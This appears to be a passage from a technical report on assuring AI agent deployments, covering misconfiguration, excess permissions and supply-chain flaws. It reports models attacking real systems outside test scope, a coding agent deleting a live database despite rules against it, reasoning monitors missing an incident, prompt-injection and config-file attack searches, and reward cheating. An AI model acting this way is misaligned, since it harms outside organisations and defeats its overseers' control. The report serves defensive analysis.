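The researchers then edited the record to make the internet look more clearly real, and restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on a false belief that the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made it act this way less often.

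When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if three more turns had passed. The original run contained almost 1,900 actions, so a limit stated once at the start might have had little influence by the end.

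Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. The edited records cannot fully reproduce the original environment, other language models graded most of the results, and a model restarted halfway through a record inherits the misbehaviour already in that record. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The other models fit the July account somewhat better. The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a replica of the whole internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the right name and the exercise machine could reach it. That access came from the misconfiguration, but it looked like permission. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

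Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a closed network. This is compatible with its finding of misalignment, because each incident needed both an open connection and a model that would attack what it found there. But a company runs such tests because it does not yet know how the model will behave, so it cannot rely on the model's good behaviour as a backup for the network setting.

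Anthropic tried out new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic analysed, but missed this one because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The monitors and the model would have failed for the same reason. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents first disclosed.

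Agents can take unsanctioned action even when the network setting is correct, as a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute attributed 17 of these to one model, which was Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI attributes the other two to its GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

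The institute's prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not explain what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists this omission and the disabled safeguards among the possible contributing factors that the institute identified. The omission is a design error, since the prompt and the network were both as the testers had planned. The case is therefore evidence that the misconfiguration at Irregular does not fully explain the models' conduct. It also shows the value of monitoring the network. The institute discovered the activity three days after its test began, whereas the first known incident at Irregular, in January, went undiscovered for about seven months.

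The choice of model also matters. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation, but even 30% would be far too high if the model's own restraint were the only safeguard.

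### Harmless-looking settings

The setting at Irregular had a correct value, and anyone could have found the error by testing the connection. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw are harder to check. Users customise an OpenClaw agent by editing text files, including a "soul" file for its values, a memory file, and a "heartbeat" file of chores it performs at intervals without being asked. They also install skills, which are files that explain how to use an outside service. A safety argument is unlikely to specify what the soul file should contain.

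Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, built a program that looks for harmless-seeming versions of these files that lead an agent to do harm. For each skill they generated between two and five harmful target actions and discarded the mildest. One target for a skill that controls loudspeakers was to raise the volume to unsafe levels. The search then runs as follows:

1. It starts from a fresh installation and an ordinary task.
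2. A language model proposes five new configurations, each changing one file. It may not ask for the target action or use manipulation such as hidden instructions.
3. The agent runs in each configuration with simulated tools, so that no real service is at risk.
4. A judge model decides whether the agent performed the target action and rates the run's safety from 1 to 5. The search succeeds if the action occurred and the rating is 3 or lower, a condition that excludes actions the user had approved.
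5. Otherwise the configuration goes into an archive, from which the next round draws. The search ends after 25 rounds, or 125 configurations.

Each configuration in the archive receives the score h = log P × s, where P is the judge's probability that the target action occurred and s is the safety rating. Because log P is never above zero, the score is closest to zero when the action nearly happened and the run looked unsafe. The program returns to these configurations more often.

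Nöther and colleagues applied the search to the 473 most downloaded skills in a public repository, which had 1,590 target actions between them. It found a working configuration for 39.2% of the actions, and for at least one action in 75.1% of the skills. The second figure mostly follows from the first. Skills had an average of 3.4 actions each, so if the search succeeded independently on 39.2% of actions, it would succeed at least once in about 80% of skills.

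Most of the harm came from changing several files in combination. Changing a single file produced the target action in only 8.3% of cases, and successful searches changed 2.5 files on average. In one example, a new principle of "digital hygiene" in the soul file discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation, while the heartbeat file scheduled a regular clean-up of a workplace chat. Together, these edits led the agent to delete messages en masse. In fault-tree terms, the two edits form a minimal cut set, and a reviewer who considers each file separately may approve both. The heartbeat file was involved in 68.7% of the successes, in part because the agent seldom contacted the user while doing routine tasks.

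A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as benign, but it checked only for direct instructions to do harm and for manipulation, so a file that discourages an agent from asking permission could pass. A security engineer would probably reject some of these files. The result still casts doubt on automatic scans that look for malicious text. On a subset of 100 skills, the repository's own scan flagged 38% and the malware scanner VirusTotal flagged 15%, while CONTRA found a harmful configuration for 80%. Nöther and colleagues point out that the scans were built to find a different problem.

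They also conclude that a misconfigured agent poses a substantially greater risk than one under attack from outside, because instructions planted in a tool's output elicited only 7.8% of the target actions on the same subset. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. CONTRA could learn from as many as 125 attempts at each action, so its higher success rate is partly due to the effort put into the search. Success rates also varied by model, from 32.5% with GLM-4.7-flash to 75.3% with Ministral-3-14b on a smaller set of skills.

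### How often misconfiguration causes harm

Anthropic's first search found harmful access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Neither figure measures how often environments were misconfigured, because all the runs in an environment share one network setting. Many runs on an open network will have ended harmlessly because the model found the flag in its intended place.

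The risk is concentrated in particular runs. Models usually strayed late in an exercise, after hundreds of turns, according to Irregular. Anthropic notes that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task has no solution. The rate of harm could be far above one in 10,000 among runs with an open network and an unreachable target. AISI's figure of 10 in 122, about 8%, comes from runs in which the internet was always available, but it covers only two challenges and mostly reflects one model.

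Even the low rates matter, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release, and a failure that is rare in a single run is likely to happen at least once over many runs.

Published incidents also understate the true number by an unknown amount. Anthropic's first search missed a case, the organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, and Google's incidents became public only after a newspaper asked. A company that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, will have no incidents to report. Incidents can establish that a failure is possible in real conditions and how much harm it did.

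An experiment like CONTRA has a known denominator, but its cases are not typical. Its 39.2% is the share of harmful actions for which a determined search found at least one configuration that triggered the action, and a longer search would probably raise it. Successful searches took eight rounds on average, or roughly 40 attempts by a program searching for ways to cause harm. Someone who edits an assistant's files for ordinary reasons might never find such a configuration, although a large population of users would try many different ones. Measuring how often harmful configurations arise in ordinary use would require a random sample of real users' configurations.

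The closest thing to a survey of misconfiguration is Anthropic's review of its own training environments in spring 2026. The company flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included misconfiguration, broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. It later checked its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to the compromise of an outside system. Misconfiguration seems to be fairly common in such environments, but it seems to cause serious harm much less often.

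## Excess permission

An excess permission is access or authority that a component has but does not need for its task. Suppose the retailer's developers have not decided which features the support agent will have, so they give it a database key that can read, change and delete every order. The database checks the key on each request and correctly allows them all, so the access control works as specified, but the specification allows too much access. If the safety case describes the key as reading one order at a time, the key is also misconfigured. The retailer could fix the misconfiguration by correcting the safety case to match the key, but the agent would still have access it does not need.

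An excess permission does no harm until something uses it. In a fault tree, it usually leads to harm only in combination with another event, such as a model obeying a malicious email or a thief stealing the key. That event may be easy to cause. Anyone can write to the retailer's agent as often as they like, and the permission remains until somebody removes it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

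In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder say that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They call this the principle of least privilege and recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. They present the principle as a warning rather than an absolute rule, so a design that breaks it needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

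A program can also misuse a privilege that it does need. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

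Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics. Hardy proposes using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and authorise its use. To choose an output file, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for it, and the customer had none for the billing file.

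*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives a definition for AI agents. The 2026 framework writes R for the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target at a user's request although

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent uses its own administrative access to answer.

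Letting the agent work on the user's own credentials gives the two the same rights, but the problem returns when the agent reads text that someone else wrote. If a stranger emails the agent an instruction to forward the user's contracts, the agent has a right to those contracts that the stranger lacks. The definition still fits if "user" is replaced with "author of the text". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term in this wider way, for an agent that injected content manipulates into serving an attacker.

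Unlike a conventional program, a language model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such models "inherently confusable". He explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it and has no built-in boundary between an instruction and a document. Training and filters make an attack harder but don't rule it out. The article therefore recommends a rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The retailer's agent could then do only what a customer may do while it is reading that customer's email.

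### Counting what an agent can reach

A component's reach is the set of data, systems and actions that it can affect, directly or through others. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) measures reach by counting pairs of one operation and one resource. Its example is a coding agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in collections called repositories. With a common type of broad access token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. If the user can access 50 repositories, the agent's reach is roughly 2,000 pairs. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two pairs, because the task takes two read-only tools.

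The same count can be applied to the retailer. Suppose it has 500,000 orders on file and 120,000 emails in its support mailbox, and a typical enquiry comes from a customer with three orders. The table compares credentials copied from a support manager's account with credentials the harness issues for a single email.

| Connected system | Manager's credentials | Pairs | Credentials for one email | Pairs |
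|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read, change or delete any order | 1,500,000 | Read the sender's orders | 3 |
| Mailbox | Read or delete any stored email | 240,000 | Read this email | 1 |
| Payment service | Refund any order | 500,000 | Refund the sender's orders, up to 50 pounds each | 3 |
| Total | | 2,240,000 | | 7 |

Outgoing mail is not in the table because the number of possible addresses has no useful limit. The manager's credentials can send mail to anyone, while the narrower credentials allow only one reply to the sender.

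The count treats reading an order and deleting it as equal, so it needs to be accompanied by an estimate of the worst loss. If every order was worth 40 pounds, the agent could pay out 20 million pounds with the manager's payment key and 120 pounds with the narrower key. Because no refund would exceed 50 pounds, the agent could pay out the full 20 million without breaking the refund property, which limits the amount per order but does not limit the number of orders.

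Indirect access is harder to count. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate it by asking whether there is any way that a certain O'Hara could access file X. O'Hara may have no access today but be able to change the file's access rules, or to change who may change them. For an agent, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. List the credentials that the agent holds.
2. List everything that those credentials open.
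3. Look there for further credentials, and for any power to grant access.
4. Add these to the list and repeat until nothing new turns up.

If one of the 120,000 stored emails contains the password to the accounts system, the manager's mailbox key also gives access to that system, so the total in the table is too low.

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send information out can be led to leak the data. Parkinson and colleagues stress that this danger comes from the combination, not from any single action. The retailer's agent needs all three capabilities to do its job, even with the narrow credentials. It is protected because the orders it can read and the address it can write to belong to the same customer, provided the harness has identified that customer correctly.

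A task can also have more than one minimal set of permissions. To confirm a delivery date, the agent could read either the order record or the shop's confirmation email. Neither permission includes the other, and they expose different information. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds no standard rule for choosing between such sets and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

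### How excess builds up

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it use an employee's account. That account has the permissions for the employee's whole job, but the agent may do only a small part of it. Michael Scott, security chief of the data-access company Immuta, first checks whether an agent has its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. An agent may also work for several employees with different permissions. If it keeps all of their access, it has more than any one of them.

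An agent can also keep a permission after finishing the step that justified it, a problem *Lingering Authority* (2026) studies in coding agents. The retailer's agent handles 10,000 emails a month. If each email came from a different sender with three orders, and the agent kept every key, it could read 30,000 orders by the end of the month, even though each key was narrow when the harness issued it.

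Delegation spreads excess permissions to other agents. Suppose the support agent hands delivery questions to a second agent and passes on its own keys. The second agent can now pay refunds, and a malicious email can influence it through the support agent's summary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language models are particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. It also describes orphaned agents, which keep running after the agent that started them is shut down. When a company withdraws a permission during a long task, the change has to interrupt every agent in the chain, because a check made at the start of the task will be out of date.

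*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a harness that gives each sub-agent only the access its subtask needs, and never more than the delegating agent has. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that every step should be traceable to a grant by a person. Scott points out that otherwise the security team may have only a log entry showing that a service account read sensitive data, with no indication of who authorised it or why.

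### Three incidents

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Despite written rules against destructive actions, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that the company had no idea the token could also delete volumes at Railway, its hosting provider.

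Railway agreed that the token had more access than the work required. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the broadest scope, covering the whole account, and that Railway's interface accepted the command as it would any valid request. Abdelwahab adds that the right scope existed but was not obvious to the person creating the token. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* casts doubt on whether the right scope existed, because even Railway's narrowest token, which covers one environment of one project, can delete the volumes there. A narrower token would have put fewer volumes at risk, but one able to change the live site's domains could still have deleted the live site's data. Railway later recovered the database and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that customers can now reverse such deletions for 48 hours.

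The same month, Vercel, which hosts websites for developers, disclosed a breach that began with an AI office tool. The sequence below combines Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), from the tool's maker, with the bulletin that Vercel (2026) published:

1. A Vercel employee signed up for the tool with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions.
2. An attacker broke into Context AI's systems and probably stole OAuth tokens, the credentials that let one service act on a person's account at another.
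3. The attacker used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, took over the employee's account there, and from it entered the employee's Vercel account.
4. The attacker then read settings belonging to Vercel's customers. The customers had not marked these as sensitive, but they could include passwords and keys.

A tool for making documents and spreadsheets hardly needs every permission on a corporate account. Context AI says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant them, while Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context AI. Both failures contributed. Neither company lists the individual permissions, so it is unclear how much a narrower grant would have hindered the attacker.

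A larger breach in August 2025 also relied on stolen OAuth tokens. They belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. According to SC Media, the breach affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, disclosed that it was one of them. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, reported that the attackers exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Because customers sometimes paste keys into such messages, Cloudflare told them to consider anything they had shared that way compromised. Judging by what such products do, a chat agent that handles one conversation at a time seems to have little need to export every case in bulk.

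The PocketOS deletion required a model to make a bad decision. A better-behaved model would not have prevented the Vercel and Drift breaches, because the attackers used the agents' tokens directly.

### What the surveys measure

Three surveys from 2026 suggest that excess permission is common. Help Net Security reported two of them, in *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* and *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, and IT Brew reported the third in *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*.

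| Sponsor | Sample | Main answers on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies | At about four in ten organisations, agents reach data outside their approval; 40% of developers give agents persistent access; 33% of developers who use agents report an incident tied to over-privileged non-human accounts |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% claim to see how AI accesses their data and systems, but 49% can audit every action; only a quarter name defined permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control |
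| Cequence, through Enterprise Management Associates | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations deploying or evaluating agents | 65% have had an agent act outside its intended scope; 48.5% are very confident that their agents have no excess access; 32.7% give agents least-privilege access |

All three sponsors sell remedies for the problem they asked about. 1Password, for instance, is building a service that issues credentials to agents. The surveys also record what people believe about access, not the access itself, and the two can differ. In the Cequence survey, at least 15.8% of the organisations must have been very confident that their agents had no excess access without having provisioned least privilege. The error could go in either direction, since a company with poor logs may not know what its agents have reached. 1Password's 33% covers all non-human accounts, including ordinary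 scripts as well as AI agents.

Better measurements exist for older kinds of software. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Some unused permissions may still be needed, because some jobs arise only once a year. Agents, however, sometimes use permissions that a task does not require. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

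### Whether agents need broad permissions

Companies have a reason to give agents broad access. An agent is useful because it can take on varied work, but nobody can list in advance everything that work will require, and an agent that keeps stopping for permission saves little time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) supports this view with the technical argument that an engineer can derive a conventional program's permissions from its stated function, whereas a language model can perform many functions. The GitHub agent that now only reads issues may later have to change code. Asking the user each time is a poor solution, since users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of the requests they saw. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

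Some ways of restricting an agent reduce its usefulness more than others. *SkillScope* (2026) compared ways to restrict the skills that users add to an agent. Removing the excess actions outright substantially damaged legitimate work. Blocking them by default, but allowing them when the current task required and authorised them, preserved the agent's usefulness. It also reduced the number of over-privileged skills from 95 to 13 and over-privileged actions from 279 to 31.

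Companies assign permissions to human staff by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which software can use to predict the permissions needed when each task is assigned. The evaluation found this feasible. The predictions can still be wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended. The harness in *Authority Is Not a String* reduces the risk from manipulated prompts by fixing the maximum permissions from trusted input before the agent reads anything else.

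Training can also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained agents to avoid authority that a task does not need. In a study of 400 tasks, this cut the rate of excess-authority events by 6.99 percentage points without loss of capability. They regard such training as a supplement to enforced limits.

The case for broad access is weak for the retailer, whose agent does the same few things 10,000 times a month. It is stronger for a general coding agent, but some permissions are still easy to rule out. PocketOS's staff could not have foreseen every task their agent would take on, but they could have ruled out needing to delete a database to manage web domains. Railway did not offer a token that allowed managing domains without also allowing database deletion.

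## Unpatched components and shared software

A company can choose every setting correctly, grant no unnecessary access, and still run software that an attacker can take over. There are three ways this can happen:

- An unpatched component contains a security flaw for which a fix exists, but the company has not installed the fix.
- An undiscovered flaw is one that neither the software's maintainers nor the company knows about, although an attacker may.
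- An altered component arrives from its supplier with harmful code inside, either because the supplier put it there or because someone broke into the supplier's systems.

Staff can rule out unpatched components by comparing the installed versions with public records of flaws, installing the fixes and checking that they work. This holds only as of the last comparison, so the assurance argument must still allow for the time between the announcement of a flaw and the installation of its fix.

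Testing finds some flaws, but no procedure can rule out undiscovered ones. Anyone arguing that a system is safe therefore has to assume that some flaws remain and show that the harm from them would be limited.

A company can partly protect itself against altered components by recording a digital fingerprint of the version it reviewed and refusing to install anything else. This keeps out later changes, but if the reviewed version already contained harmful code that the reviewers missed, the fingerprint will match and the company will install it.

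### The trusted base

Most of the software in a deployed agent is ordinary. Serving software runs the model, a gateway passes requests to one of several models, an agent framework supplies the harness, and a package service delivers the code libraries they all need. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this software as new, fast-changing and poorly protected. For *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), Dong, Chen and colleagues collected 688 public projects for building and running AI systems. Of these, 262 began in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026.

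Claims about a model depend on this software because the filters and monitors run on it. Someone who controls the retailer's server can switch off the output filter, change a reply after the filter has approved it, or delete the log entries a monitor would read. A better-behaved model would not help, just as it would not have helped in the Vercel and Drift breaches.

In security engineering, the trusted computing base, or trusted base, is the set of components that every guarantee depends on. "Trusted" here means that the guarantees fail if the component fails, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) argues that serving software belongs in this base. This software reuses stored computations across requests, so a flaw can let one request interfere with another or corrupt an answer without producing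 an error message. At the retailer, such a flaw could mix two customers' conversations even without an attacker.

A flaw in the trusted base can cause safeguards that otherwise back each other up to fail together. If two filters run on one server, improving them does little to protect against a takeover of that server, just as improving the harness and the payment key did little about their shared settings file. Putting one safeguard on a separate system would help more. If the payment company enforces the refund limit on its own computers, an attacker who controls the retailer's server can't lift the limit without also obtaining an approver's password.

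According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), flaws in shared internal software broke the isolation of the company's evaluations in July 2026, and OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes.

### Exploited flaws in Langflow and Starlette

Langflow is a widely used tool for building agents. On 17 March 2026 its developers announced a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a Langflow server without logging in. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, reports attacks within about 20 hours of the announcement. Sysdig runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and SC Media dates the first automated scanning of these servers to the afternoon of 18 March.

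MITRE published the official record of the flaw, *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), on 20 March. Five days later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A company that waited for either notice would have left its server open while attacks were under way.

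CISA rated the technical impact as "total", meaning an attacker gains full control of the software. Agents built with Langflow need keys to databases and other services, so the damage can spread to those systems. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SC Media that attackers were collecting these keys and that the harm to connected systems could far exceed the initial break-in.

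It was also unclear which version fixed the flaw. MITRE's record gives 1.9.0 as the first safe version but also links to the earlier release 1.8.2 as a patch. VPN Central's *CISA adds actively exploited Langflow flaw to KEV* (2026) mentions a researcher's report that 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, despite its release notes. A company that has installed a patch therefore needs to test whether it fixed the flaw.

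CISA listed at least two more Langflow flaws in the following months. VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* (2026) covers one that CISA added to the catalogue in May 2026. It was first recorded in 2025 and affects versions up to 1.6.9. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the other, which came to light by August and affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. A company that had followed the earlier advice and moved to 1.9.0 had removed the flaw announced in March but still had this one.

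Starlette is a deeper software component that handles web requests for many Python programs, including the serving program vLLM, the gateway LiteLLM and many connectors. The public register GCVE (2026) records a flaw, published on 26 May 2026 and fixed in version 1.0.1, that let outsiders get past some access checks in programs built on Starlette. Open Source For You's *Starlette Host Header Flaw Threatens 400,000+ Dependent GitHub Projects* (2026) indicates roughly how many programs might be affected, although only those that checked access in a certain way were vulnerable.

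An expert at the security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw in Starlette while auditing vLLM, according to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026). The official severity rating covers Starlette by itself, and OSTIF, which managed the audit, thinks it greatly understates the danger to programs built on Starlette. In a gateway, for example, the flaw could expose the controls for managing keys.

Hanwate (2026), in a record for the software company Red Hat, describes a related flaw that vLLM inherited from the web software beneath it. From version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, the flaw let people use a model without the access key its operator had set. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September CISA added flaws in Starlette and LiteLLM to its catalogue.

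### Tampered releases

An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package can compromise its users without finding a flaw in it. In three cases from 2026, installing or running the new version was enough to expose a company's credentials. The table draws on the LiteLLM maintainers' notice, *Security Update: Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), an advisory from the AI company Mistral (2026), and two public records for Guardrails AI, GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) and OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026).

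| Package | Purpose | Exposure | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Passes requests to many companies' models | On PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March | Collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets |
| Mistral's Python kit 2.4.6 | Connects programs to Mistral's models | On PyPI for about three hours on 12 May | Collected credentials, on Linux machines only |
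| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Checks a model's inputs and outputs | Researchers identified it about two hours after its release on 11 May | Stole credentials and tried to spread to other packages |

The LiteLLM maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used when preparing releases. The attacker then uploaded the altered versions to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The attack did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the published package with the source would have revealed the change, and the maintainers later checked their earlier releases this way.

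Users who had pinned LiteLLM to one exact version avoided the altered releases. But pinning also holds back fixes. OSTIF warns that many AI tools carry their own pinned copy of Starlette, so updating the copy on the server leaves the others vulnerable. The company has to find and rebuild every bundle that contains a pinned copy, which requires an inventory of its components.

The Guardrails AI case shows that a safeguard can introduce a new weak link. A team installs a filtering library to back up the model's own refusals, so a harmful reply gets through only if both fail. But the library may run with access to the agent's database key. If it does, an attacker who compromises the library can steal the key and take customer records, even if the filter catches every harmful reply and no other component fails.

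The Mistral and Guardrails AI releases belonged to one campaign. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that it affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and two on PyPI. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the campaign also affected two OpenAI employees and that the attackers took a limited set of credentials from the company's internal code repositories. Packages from different makers can therefore fail together, so a company gains less than it might expect from spreading its dependencies among several suppliers.

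### Inherited risk

The retailer might buy its support agent from a vendor that uses an agent framework, which uses LiteLLM. LiteLLM's notice warns that a project could have installed an altered version through another package, without listing LiteLLM as a dependency itself. The retailer would then have depended on the security of Trivy, a scanner that neither it nor its vendor had chosen.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes this as a general problem. Building an AI system from scratch is very expensive, so developers use models, datasets and tools made by others. They often know little or nothing about how those components were trained or where they run, and they lack a process for measuring the risk they take on. The makers of a component know its security assumptions, such as that it will run behind a particular kind of web server, but a company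 several steps down the supply chain may never see them.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that developers state and justify their own security assumptions about each component, even one whose workings they cannot inspect. For each flaw, they then ask what an attacker could do to the AI system's parts, including its inputs, outputs and training data. For example, an attacker who can rewrite the description of one tool can add to the model's input but can't rewrite all of it. Developers can reuse this analysis when a new attack appears, without studying the entire system again.

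The retailer could have recorded the assumption that "the gateway's published package matches its reviewed source". This would have been false for about 40 minutes on 24 March, but recording it would still have given the retailer a specific claim to check before each installation.

OSTIF describes a "responsibility gap": if Starlette's maintainer had not fixed the flaw, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves. The maintainer had no obligation to them and was handling many other security reports at the time. An assurance argument that relies on prompt fixes may therefore depend on one volunteer's spare time, and no supplier contract will mention that dependency.

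### From disclosure to attack

Several measurements agree that attackers now move faster, although they measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication of a flaw to CISA's catalogue (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Mean time for the same interval (Rapid7) | 61 days | 28.5 days |
| Average time from disclosure to exploitation (Mandiant and Google) | 32 days | 5 days |
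| Average time from disclosure to exploitation (ThreatCluster) | 53 days in 2024 | About 8 hours in 2026 |

The Rapid7 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). The Mandiant and Google figures come from DefenderMate's *Your Exploitation Window Just Collapsed* (2026), and the last row comes from ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026).

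CISA's catalogue lags behind the attacks. CISA added the Langflow flaw announced in March five days after MITRE's record of it appeared, which matches Rapid7's median, but Sysdig had seen attacks two days before the record existed. Rapid7's figures are therefore better evidence of a trend than of how long a company has to respond.

Defenders have become slower to patch flaws over the same period. The median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 43 days, according to ThreatCluster, which cites Verizon's 2026 breach report. The share of organisations that fully patch such flaws fell from 38% to 26%. One likely reason is the number of flaws to fix, since public registers added more than 48,000 in 2025.

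Rapid7 attributes the faster attacks to AI and automation. The intervals alone don't show how much of the change is due to AI rather than better conventional tools, but Dong and colleagues provide direct evidence of one way AI speeds up the search for flaws. They gave a system of language-model agents eight published flaws and had it look for similar ones in 20 other projects. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Across this test and a separate case study, it found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, 11 of which developers had acknowledged when the paper appeared. Many of these projects perform the same functions and contain the same mistakes even when they share no code. An attacker with a similar system could use the announcement of a flaw in one product to find undiscovered flaws in competing products.

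Faster patching cannot prevent every attack. DefenderMate cites a finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers used 28.96% of known exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were disclosed. In most of those cases, a company that patched that same day could still have been too late. Prompt patching could have closed the other 71% before the first known attack.

### Patching a system that has already been assured

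After an update, the company is running a version of a component that it has not tested. A new version of the harness may handle approvals differently, and a new version of the serving software may change the model's output, so earlier test results may not apply to the updated system. The CrowdStrike crash of 2024 showed how much damage a faulty update can do when many machines install it at once.

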